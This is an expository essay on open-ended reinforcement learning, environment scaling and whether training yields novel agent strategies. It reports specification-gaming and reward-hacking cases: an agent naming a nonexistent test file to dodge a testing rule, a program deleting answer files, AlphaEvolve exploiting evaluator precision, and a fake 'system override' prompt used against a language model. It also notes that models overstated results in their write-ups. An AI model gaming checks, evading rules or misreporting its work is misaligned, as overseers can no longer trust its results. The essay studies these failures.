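The source of the reward is central to Silver and Sutton's argument. Today, a human expert often scores an agent's plan without anyone carrying it out, so the agent cannot discover a better plan that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which measure the results of an agent's actions. A materials agent could earn reward for the strength of a material in a simulator, and a language tutor for its student's exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by reporting whether a cake was good after eating it, rather than guessing from the recipe. Silver and Sutton predict that agents that act freely and learn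 from results will "discover strategies that might never occur to a human".

Silver and Sutton accept that maximizing one fixed signal would not make an agent do what its user wants. They suggest that the user state a goal, such as getting fitter, and that a separate network combine signals like heart rate and sleep into a reward. The network would then adjust the combination over time based on how satisfied the user is.

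The case for grounded reward is strongest where the consequences are easy to observe and hard to misread, as when a checker accepts or rejects a proof. It is weaker for other signals on their list, such as profit, exam results and "likes", because an agent could raise any of these in ways its user would hate. Their remedy relies on human judgement again, though people would now judge results instead of plans. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is applying an extreme form of the idea. According to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a page by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, the company trains agents by reinforcement learning with no human data.

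### Move 37 and human Go players

Go provides the best evidence that people can use what an agent discovers. AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, learned first from human games and then by self-play. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. On its 37th move in the second game, it played on the fifth line from the edge, next to one of Lee's stones, at a stage when professionals normally played closer to the edge. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there. The stone turned out to be well placed, and AlphaGo won the game. Lee later said the program had made him question human creativity.

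One famous move shows that an agent can surprise experts, but not that experts can learn from it. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for a lasting effect in 5.8 million moves that Go professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a later superhuman program, to compare each move with the best one. The quality of human play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2016 and 2017.

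Play also became more original. For each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence nobody in their records had played before. That move naturally comes later as the records grow, but after 2016 it suddenly began to come earlier.

New moves improved after superhuman programs appeared. Before then, moves that departed from all recorded games scored on average 0.61 points lower on the researchers' quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.09 points, because new moves had improved by 1.11 points and familiar ones by 0.60.

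Tests by Shin and colleagues suggest that players did not improve only by memorising the programs' moves. The roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved, as did moves made just after an opponent had left the line KataGo would have played. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, where memorised answers are impractical because 99% of games had already left all recorded sequences by move 21.

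The study can't fully separate the effect of AlphaGo's games from that of the training tools players gained soon afterwards, and Shin and colleagues say only that AI "may have" prompted players to explore. Either way, the players benefited from strategies that no person had taught the programs. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, found fundamentally new strategies in chess as well as Go.

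A good move in AlphaGo's training is also a good move on a wooden board because the rules are identical, but box surfing would fail on a real floor. The hopeful case is therefore strongest where training has exactly the same rules as the setting where people will use the result, as in board games, formal proofs and some software.

### More environments for language-model agents

In 2026, much of the hope has moved to environment scaling, which means training language-model agents in many more settings. The term covers several practices, which Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) try to separate in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*. An agent that shops online could make more attempts at the same purchase, receive more kinds of shopping tasks, or visit shops with different buttons, rules and error messages. They reserve "environment scaling" for the last of these, where the setting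 itself works differently. They argue that an agent needs such changes to learn how to cope with an unfamiliar world, and that more practice in one world cannot replace them. They count two environments as different only if an agent probing them could tell them apart, so new code that behaves the same way does not create a new environment.

Their paper states a position and does not test it. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a layer of software that modifies an existing environment without changing how it checks for success. For a household task such as putting a clean mug on a desk, the software can hide the mug in a drawer, remove a command that jumps between places or add a second chore. A program built on the same language model as the agent watches the agent work, identifies a weakness and writes a modification that targets it. The program keeps the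 modification only if new attempts suggest that the task is challenging but still possible.

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues measured how scores rise as the number of environments grows, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They left the model's parameters unchanged, and the agent turned its experience into short written skills that it could look up later. It solved 47.67% of the test problems without skills and 54.79% with skills from 300 modified environments. Skills from 300 unmodified environments brought it to 52.13%, so the modifications account for 2.66 points of the 7.12-point gain, or about 11 of the 407 test problems. Scores in the paper's main results on the same benchmark varied between runs by about the same amount, so this difference alone would not be convincing. The evidence is stronger because they found advantages of 2.7 to 3.7 points with each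 of four different models.

*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) varied the software through which an agent works while keeping the tasks the same. The team prepared three versions each of the instructions, tools, feedback, handling of past messages and working procedure, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations. They used 18 of these in training, then tested the agents on 18 others and on Claude Code, a commercial coding tool outside the 243. Unlike the EnvHarness experiments with written skills, this training changed the models themselves.

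| Comparison | Less varied training | More varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: software problems, written skills | 52.13 | 54.79 |
| Huang and colleagues: household tasks, familiar arrangements, reinforcement learning | 81.4 | 87.9 |
| Huang and colleagues: household tasks, unfamiliar arrangements, reinforcement learning | 89.6 | 88.8 |
| Bai and colleagues: average over three benchmarks, smaller model | 29.81 | 39.04 |
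| Bai and colleagues: average over three benchmarks, larger model | 37.29 | 42.78 |

Bai and colleagues' results support the claim that variety removes accidental solutions. On a set of professional tasks in Claude Code, the smaller model scored 6.78 before training, 5.79 after training with a single set-up, and 14.83 after varied training. Practice in one set-up had taught it habits that didn't carry over. In the household tasks, however, the modified environments improved performance only on familiar arrangements, so variety doesn't always help with unfamiliar ones.

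Researchers also lack good ways to measure the diversity and complexity of the environments they are scaling. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that research on these measures lags behind the well-established methods for checking whether an environment works correctly. Nobody has yet established a law that predicts how much an agent's ability will grow with more environments.

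These gains don't show that the agents invented anything, because a success rate counts the problems an agent solved, whether it used a new method or one from a textbook. The skills that Huang and colleagues publish are mostly ordinary programming practice, such as running only the relevant tests or searching the code for a working example. Often the environment largely determined what the skill would be. For example, one modification added an option to the agent's test commands that made testing stop at the first failure, and the agent then recorded using that option as a skill.

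One of the published skills is more inventive. A modification cut short any test run that did not name a specific file or folder. The agent was working on the testing program itself and only needed to check that it recognised a new option, so the agent named a file that did not exist. This satisfied the rule and avoided a slow search through the real tests. The solution was efficient for that task, but it also got around a rule meant to make the agent choose which tests to run.

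## The worrying view: the same search finds what nobody wanted

Researchers who worry about rich environments start from the fact that a score that counts only finished tasks cannot show whether an agent evaded a rule along the way, as the agent with the nonexistent test file did. Some argue that a richer setting contains more ways to score than anyone can check. Others argue that a system designed to keep producing new things will eventually produce something whose safety nobody could have judged in advance.

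### More combinations than anyone can check

Suppose that a strategy combines three elements of an environment, as box surfing combined a ramp, a box and the rule for how agents move. With n elements, the number of possible combinations of three is

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6

Ten elements allow 120 combinations of three, and 40 elements allow 9,880. A designer with time to check 200 combinations can cover all of the smaller environment but only 2% of the larger one. If one combination in 1,000 contains a serious loophole, the smaller environment probably has none, and the designer will find any that exists. The larger one has about ten, and a designer who checks 200 combinations at random has roughly a four in five chance of missing them all. Unlike these random checks, the agent's search is guided by reward. When the agent stumbles on a loophole that increases its reward, training makes it use that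 loophole more.

The count is crude. Most combinations do nothing interesting, and one general test, such as whether any body gains energy from nowhere, can cover thousands of them at once. But strategies can use more than three elements, and 40 elements allow 91,390 combinations of four.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn a similar idea into a theorem about agents with tools. Each tool adds at least one thing that an agent can do well or badly, such as using the tool correctly. Some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the output of one is suitable input for the other. If a fraction α of the pairs interact, an agent with T tools has at least this many qualities to evaluate:

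T + α × T(T − 1)/2

If 40% of pairs of tools interact, 10 tools give 28 qualities and 100 tools give 2,080. A team that builds two checks for every tool covers 71% of the qualities with 10 tools, but less than 10% with 100. Coverage keeps falling toward zero as tools are added, unless the number of checks grows with the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score does not help, because it gives the agent only one direction in which to improve.

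They then ask how an agent divides a limited amount of effort among these qualities, using a model that economists developed for employees whose work is only partly measurable. The agent gives each quality a weight:

- **Measured quality:** λr + (1 − λ)w
- **Unmeasured quality:** (1 − λ)w

Here w is how much the designer values the quality and r is how much the evaluation rewards it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the score, rather than the designer's real aim, drives the agent's behaviour. Since unmeasured qualities earn no reward, the agent puts less effort into them than the designer wants.

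For example, suppose two qualities matter equally, but the team measures only one. If w and r are 1, λ is 0.5, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the designer would split the effort evenly, but the agent puts 80% into the measured quality. Total quality is then about 5% lower than an even split would give.

The theorem shows that some neglect is unavoidable under these assumptions, but it can be mild. Wang and Huang write that the severity of reward hacking grows "without bound" as agents gain tools, but that doesn't follow from falling coverage alone. With the same settings, the loss is about 3% for both the agent with 10 tools and the one with 100, although the second has far lower coverage. If λ is 0.9, the loss rises from about 12% to about 42%. The danger of adding tools therefore depends heavily on whether the agent mainly pursues the task or the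 score, which is a separate question about training. Wang and Huang propose giving the same model more tools and checking whether its unmeasured qualities get worse, but they leave that experiment to future work.

### High scores for the wrong thing

Lehman and colleagues collected anecdotes of searches exploiting loopholes. In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software researcher, tried to evolve a controller for the cable that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. The score favoured stops that put little mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected slow progress, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force too large for the program to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

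Closing one loophole can open another. Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures to jump, and he scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that earned high scores by standing still. Krcah then scored them by the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on top of a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Some scored nearly ten times better than before without jumping.

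In another project, the search evolved computer programs and scored them by how closely their output matched the correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, although they were plainly broken. One program had deleted the answer files. The scoring routine treated the missing files as a perfect match, so every other program got full marks too.

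Charles Ofria, who studies digital organisms, wanted to prevent them from evolving to reproduce faster. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction sped up anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same kind of random inputs as the main environment. Some tasks sped up reproduction, and the organisms began to do them only some of the time. An organism that did them half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and could then reproduce faster in the main environment. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking reproduction in the main environment.

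Lehman and colleagues think this kind of specification gaming is probably the most common surprise in the field. Their cases are strong evidence that a search will raise its score by whatever means it finds, intended or not. They are weaker evidence that richer environments make the problem worse, because most of these environments were quite simple. In Feldt's simulator, one faulty calculation was enough to make the gaming possible. The case of the deleted files fits the counting argument better, since the trick was possible only because the programs could reach files they had no need to change.

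### The same problem in mathematics

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, combines evolutionary search with a language model. It keeps a population of computer programs, and the language model rewrites the better ones. An evaluator supplied by the user runs and scores each new program. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The researchers also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem.

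Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians on the team, gives an example in a blog post, *math discovery at scale* (2025). Paul Erdős had asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. The team asked AlphaEvolve for a counterexample, and its evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners so close together that the evaluator counted different distances as equal. Under the team's published scoring formula, which penalises polygons with very short sides, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner had three others at equal distances, but none in which every corner had four.

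A similar precaution helped with the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can slide around a corner in a corridor. The team counted only the parts of the sofa that it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout, so a sofa could not pass through a wall between two checks. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best possible sofa and found new designs for variants of the problem. Georgiev and colleagues lost time to the tricks, but preventing them made the search more useful, and they conclude that a well-designed evaluator is key to finding new results.

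In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to solve a logic puzzle by writing programs that questioned a weaker language model. Readers of Tao's post noticed that one question with a perfect score began with a fake "system override", which ordered the model to drop its usual rules and tell the truth. This illustrates the counting argument better than the older anecdotes do, because the trick depended on the language model the team had added to the environment. An ordinary logic puzzle has no characters that will obey such an order.

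Google now treats these tricks as a normal part of using the system. The *Reward hacking prevention* page in Google Cloud's AlphaEvolve documentation lists exploitation of the evaluator among the known risks. It also warns that if breaking a rule only lowers the score, AlphaEvolve may produce solutions that ignore the rule and still score higher overall.

### Unpredictability as part of the design

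More checking helps when the designer knows what a good result would look like. In the position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that this is not enough for a system meant to keep inventing. They adopt the definition of open-endedness from Hughes and colleagues, with its conditions of novelty and learnability. Their argument has five steps:

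1. An open-ended system keeps producing novel things, so there will always be later products that are harder to predict from what an observer knew at time t.
2. A product that is harder to predict is one to which the observer gives a lower probability. This holds for common measures of prediction error.
3. To judge a product's safety before it exists, the observer has to estimate its harm from what they know at time t.
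4. Some of the things the system could produce would be very harmful. A system that makes scientific discoveries might, for instance, discover how to make a dangerous biological agent.
5. The system's early products may therefore all be acceptable and a later one unacceptable, and an inspection at time t cannot rule this out.

To make the last step precise, Sheth and colleagues write Rₜ(A) for the harm that an observer at time t expects from product A, and ε for the most harm anyone should accept. A safety certificate fails if, for some product A₁ and a later product A₂,

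Rₜ(A₁) ≤ ε but Rₜ(A₂) > ε

The formula uses the observer's knowledge at time t for both products, so it describes a later product that the observer can already tell is too risky. It does not quite capture the more troubling case, in which a product seems safe at time t, or nobody has imagined it yet, and it then turns out to be harmful.

The first two steps follow from the definition, but the fourth is a separate assumption. A system that composed new melodies forever could satisfy the novelty condition without hurting anybody. The danger of an unpredictable system depends on what it can make and affect, which differs enormously between a music program and an automated chemistry laboratory.

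Learnability also weakens the conclusion. By definition, an observer who keeps studying the system gets better at predicting any given future product, so a judgement made the day before a product appears may be much better than one made a year earlier. Sheth and colleagues therefore want safety assessment to continue for as long as the system runs. But the definition guarantees only that predictions improve, and they could improve too slowly to be useful.

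A system that can also change its own standards of success is even harder to assess. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on what current AI would need in order to innovate, concludes that the same mechanism would make such a system both open-ended and hard to constrain.

The strict form of the argument does not apply to most of the agents described so far. The hide-and-seek agents apparently ran out of strategies after six, and AlphaEvolve works toward a score its user has chosen. Sheth and colleagues accept that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use. They think the same risks exist in weaker form in language-model agents that keep memories or modify themselves, and they cite incidents with deployed agents as early signs.

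### Surprising moves and predictable results

A standard reply to arguments from unpredictability is that people can often predict an outcome without predicting how it will come about. An amateur playing a strong chess engine can't reliably predict its next move, since anyone who could would play as well as the engine, but the amateur can still predict that the engine will win. Suppose the engine has 30 legal moves that seem equally likely to an observer, and it wins 99% of its games against players of this level. The observer has a 1 in 30 chance of naming the move but a 99% chance of naming the winner. Similarly, commentators who were baffled by AlphaGo's 37th move could still have correctly predicted that AlphaGo would win.

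The reply challenges the third step of the argument. An observer can estimate a product's harm without predicting the product in detail, as long as the harm depends only on features they can predict. Sheth and colleagues accept part of this, writing that a fixed reward provides a basis for prediction because training makes high-reward behaviour more likely than low-reward behaviour.

The reply works well when people know the aim, the aim is good and the score measures it exactly. Mathematics has some of the clearest cases. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for small Kakeya sets, which are collections of points that contain a line in every direction, and it found a new construction in three dimensions. A second AI system, Deep Think, derived a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check, so people could trust the construction without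 having foreseen it.

When the score mismeasures the aim, predicting that a search will score well doesn't help predict whether it will achieve the aim. Someone watching Feldt's experiment could have correctly predicted that the search would find a controller with an excellent score, but couldn't have inferred from this whether the aircraft would survive the landing. A more powerful search makes a high score more certain, but it doesn't make the score a better measure of the aim. Chess avoids this problem because the aim is to win under the rules, which is what the score measures.

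The reply also fails when the method itself causes the harm. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that breaks the first vase it encounters because its training never taught it that vases are fragile. A prediction that the floor would end up clean could still be correct. A robot can affect everything within its reach, unlike a chess engine, whose moves are harmless because they affect only the game.

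Even a board game can lack that protection. In 1997 a class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament between programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. According to Lehman and colleagues, one student entry had evolved to request moves extremely far away. Opposing programs tried to expand their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. Someone could have correctly predicted that this program would win often without foreseeing that it would do so by crashing its opponents.

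Some methods do harm before there is a finished agent to assess. A robot that learns by trial and error may have to try a damaging movement to find out that it scores badly. Ecoffet and colleagues list as an open problem how a search can find the solutions people want without ever testing a catastrophic one.

### Creativity and control

The chess reply is weakest when a system has no fixed aim, because there is no win to predict. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three things that people often confuse. The ideal objective is what the designer hopes to get, including that nobody is harmed. The explicit incentives are what the search selects for. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue once they can learn for themselves.

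In ordinary training, the designer tries to reward the desired outcome directly. Someone who wants a fast robot, for example, rewards speed. In an open-ended search, the designer often chooses incentives by guessing which conditions will lead to interesting inventions, and so controls the results only indirectly. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy.

Biological evolution shows how much the goals of an evolved creature can differ from what evolution selected for. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction and produced human intelligence, but people do not try to maximise their number of descendants. They have desires, such as hunger and sexual desire, that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce in the environment they lived in. Hunger can contribute to obesity where food is plentiful, and contraception lets people have sex without reproducing.

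Ecoffet and colleagues see some good in this drift. They argue that much of what people value most, such as justice and creativity, would disappear if everyone pursued reproduction alone. A designer might therefore want agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them. The idea is attractive, but it makes the agents' eventual aims even harder to predict, and people who approve of the human case are judging it by human values.

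Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies that both want to develop a particular technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and restricts what they may tell one another. The free society would probably make much faster progress, but its discoveries might include more effective biological or nuclear weapons, which everyone could then read about.

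Sheth and colleagues make the stronger claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle" in which improving any two must make the third worse. They give examples but no proof, and AlphaEvolve suggests that the conflict is not universal. Its exploits were false solutions, so blocking them left more of the search for real ones. Control and creativity conflict more deeply when the unwanted result is a real discovery, such as a working weapon, because a better evaluator cannot reject it as an error.

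It is still unclear how far people can steer an open-ended process. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can sometimes reshape the products of evolution quite quickly. But Australia's release of cane toads caused ecological havoc and did nothing about the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues think that open-ended searches may have regularities at a higher level, even if their details are unpredictable. To test this, they suggest copying a search partway through and letting the copies continue with different random choices. If the copies ended up in similar places, designers could make something like the chess player's prediction about a system with no fixed aim. Hide-and-seek offers a little evidence of such regularity, since its first four strategies, though not the surprising ones, reappeared under a different training method.

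## The sceptical view: little that emerges is new

Sceptics think hopeful and worried researchers both give agents too much credit for finding strategies nobody gave them. In their view, an environment selects among behaviours that were already available to an agent and makes the successful ones more common, so apparent invention is mostly a change in how often the agent uses them.

### What the rules already allow

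A simulator's code determines what every action does in every situation, so any strategy an agent finds was possible before training began. If a hide-and-seek agent chose one of ten actions at each of the game's 240 steps, it would have 10²⁴⁰ possible sequences of actions. That finite set already includes box surfing, and training only selects it.

The argument is correct, but it would also rule out discovery in mathematics. A theory's axioms and rules of inference fix every theorem in advance, and a proof of 1,000 symbols, written in an alphabet of 50, is one of about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ possible strings. We still credit mathematicians with finding something new, because no one can use a proof until somebody has found it, and by that standard box surfing was a real discovery.

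A discovery's value is a separate question from its novelty. Mathematicians choose their axioms carefully, so they usually want to know what follows from them. Box surfing, by contrast, works only in its own arena, and the hide-and-seek agents gained little when moved to new tasks, which suggests that much else they learned was also specific to that arena. Training also cannot find a strategy that the simulator's rules exclude. That limit is little comfort to a worried designer, because a loophole the rules allow is just as harmful if nobody has noticed it.

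A stronger sceptical argument is that an agent may already have had the skills it seems to invent. The hide-and-seek agents must have learned most of their skills in training, because their network began with random settings and chance alone almost never produces a long useful sequence of actions. But developers train language models on a vast amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins, so a clever move by such a model may come straight from that writing. The same doubt applies to any language-model agent that seems inventive, including thirteen placed on a virtual island with no assigned task.

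### Measuring what a model could already do

Saying that a model "could already" solve a problem means little without a limit on the number of tries. As Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, even a program that picked words at random would eventually write the correct solution. Researchers therefore choose a number of attempts, k, and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of them succeeds. If each attempt has probability p of success, then

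pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose that reinforcement learning makes a model much better at problem A and much worse at problem B:

| | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving A in one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving B in one attempt | 1% | 0.01% |
| Average pass@1 | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Average pass@256 | 96.2% | 51.3% |

With one attempt, the trained model looks nearly three times as good as the original. The original overtakes it at eight attempts, and with 256 it will probably solve both problems, while the trained model will almost always solve only A. On the sceptical reading, training made the model reliable at something it could already do, without adding any new ability.

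### The evidence that training only sharpens

Yue and colleagues looked for this pattern in real models by comparing them before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

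The trained models solved more problems with one attempt each, but the original models caught up and generally overtook them as attempts increased. One run trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems. After 450 steps, the share of new problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%. Of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, the original version of a similar model solved 23 at least once, while the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

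Lucky guesses could explain this, since a model that makes hundreds of attempts may hit the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems in a school-level set, it had produced at least one valid solution. They also tested distillation, in which a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one. The distilled model beat the original at every number of attempts, so pass@k can detect a wider range of abilities when training produces one.

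They attribute this to pretraining, which is also what makes reinforcement learning on language possible. There are far more possible texts than possible Go moves, so a model that started by writing at random would almost never earn a reward. A pretrained model earns rewards quickly, but nearly all its attempts resemble what it would have written anyway, and training can only reinforce what it tries.

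A common training method makes the problem worse. It has the model answer each question several times and scores every attempt against the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage, meaning a reward above the average, more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

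These results are less direct evidence against the hopeful view than they first appear, because the models in the study answered one question at a time and received one verdict on each answer, with no tools and nothing to explore. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer interaction with a richer environment might lift the limit.

### How well the evidence has held up

The best-known reply, *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025), argues that longer and more carefully controlled reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve, and that earlier models had not trained for long enough.

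In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model on 1,060 competition problems chosen to avoid overlap with known training data. It beat its starting model by 11.4 percentage points with one attempt per problem but trailed it by 2.1 points with 128. Long training therefore had not removed the pattern, at least on these problems. However, two 7-billion-parameter models trained by other groups showed no reliable loss relative to their starting models with up to 128 attempts.

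Yang also found that much of the original evidence was weaker than it looked. Of four trained models that Yue and colleagues had used as leading examples, only one showed a statistically significant crossing, and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Limits on answer length can also distort the comparison. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text), one original model reached the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for a trained version. The scoring counted unfinished answers as wrong, which hid a crossing that appeared when both models had a higher limit.

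The real losses came from a small minority of problems. The original model had solved two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On average, training helped with hard problems, but on 2–3% of the problems that the original model could solve, the trained model repeatedly settled on the same wrong answer. Even when Yang supplied a long opening section of a correct solution, the model usually failed to finish it. "Sharpening" is a fair description of this, although training sometimes made the model more likely to repeat a mistake.

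A model can also gain new abilities while the total number of problems it can solve falls. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so the total fell. Later training added to these losses with almost no benefit. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

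Chen and colleagues blame training on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably almost 1, so further practice on it can hardly raise the total. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder tests. This worked because their method, unlike the group formula, still discourages wrong answers when every attempt fails.

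But failing 256 times doesn't prove that a problem was out of reach. A model with a 1 in 500 chance per attempt will fail all 256 about 60% of the time, so a modest improvement could look like a new ability. Chen and colleagues analyse this sampling noise, but no finite number of attempts can distinguish a very small chance from none.

Cai and colleagues got a larger gain by showing the model a teacher's worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what the model could solve, showed it solutions to about 20 of them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points from the original models' level, whereas it fell 0.5 points under ordinary training. But the teacher supplied the missing ideas, so the result is better evidence that reinforcement learning can build on new strategies than that it can find them.

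Sceptics sometimes draw the same conclusion from a rise in pass@k as from a fall. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that a 1-billion-parameter model's pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during training. They still conclude that training only sharpened the model, because it could already solve nearly all the problems at the start. They also trained simple detectors to find signs of reasoning mistakes inside the model, and these worked about equally well throughout training. If both a rise and a fall can support the sceptical view, pass@k alone will not settle the argument.

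### New chains of old steps

Part of the disagreement is over what should count as new. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. Its chance of completing the whole chain is

0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 70,000

so even 256 attempts would succeed only about 0.4% of the time. If training raises the reliability of each step to 98%, a single attempt succeeds 36% of the time. The model has learned no new step, but it can now solve a problem that was out of reach for any practical purpose. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that new abilities in these models arise in this way, as practice on solvable problems makes longer chains of reasoning possible.

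An experiment with a number puzzle called Countdown shows how hard it is to distinguish selecting an existing ability from learning a new one. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that a small model was trained without any puzzles whose solutions had the form A/B + C or a longer version of it. The model learned to use the pattern anyway, first in short puzzles and then in longer ones. Before this training, the model could already write the pattern, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed it. Training taught it when to use the pattern, which a teacher would call learning, though a sceptic can still call it selection.

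Whether reinforcement learning produces anything new probably depends on which skills the model has at the start. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that it produced new combinations when a model already had the separate skills they required. Without those skills, it only made existing answers more likely, and the model from before this training caught up within 32 attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) makes a bolder claim, based on artificial programming puzzles that the starting model never solved. Simple right-or-wrong rewards failed because no attempt earned one. With a different training method, a long period of exploration ended in a sudden jump to strategies beyond the starting model's reach.

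Most human inventions combine known parts, so a test of novelty that excludes new combinations would count very few of them as new. Skills can also combine in new ways, so a designer cannot assume that an agent with only familiar skills will behave in familiar ways.

### Does an environment to act in change the result?

The most relevant test for rich environments involves agents that can search for information. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a search tool and up to five rounds to use it. Some questions needed two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must first find out who directed the film. Repeated attempts with only one search each would not help.

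| 100 questions of each type, 64 attempts each | Solved before training | Solved after training | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches in order | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On questions that required searches in order, the trained agent's lead grew with the number of attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics. When the team instead trained the model to copy expert solutions to the same training questions, it solved only 73 questions of this type. Learning from its own searches evidently taught the agent something that imitation did not.

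The numbers are small, though. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22% of the time. Combining both types of search question gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. The environment was also far from rich, with one tool and ten paragraphs to search for each question. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training shifted the agent toward strategies it already had, and that most of the improvement came from how it used the information it found. Their experiment suggests that interaction can extend what an agent achieves, but doesn't show how much more a varied environment would add.

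### Research results in 2026

A result can be new to humanity even if the model could have produced it before reinforcement learning. Suppose a model would write a correct proof of a new theorem once in 10,000 attempts before this training and once in ten after it. The training has only sharpened an ability the model already had, but people still gain a theorem they did not have. Two results from October 2026 seem at first to conflict on whether AI produces anything new to people.

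*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Despite experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. According to Epoch AI, the models' write-ups also overstated their results.

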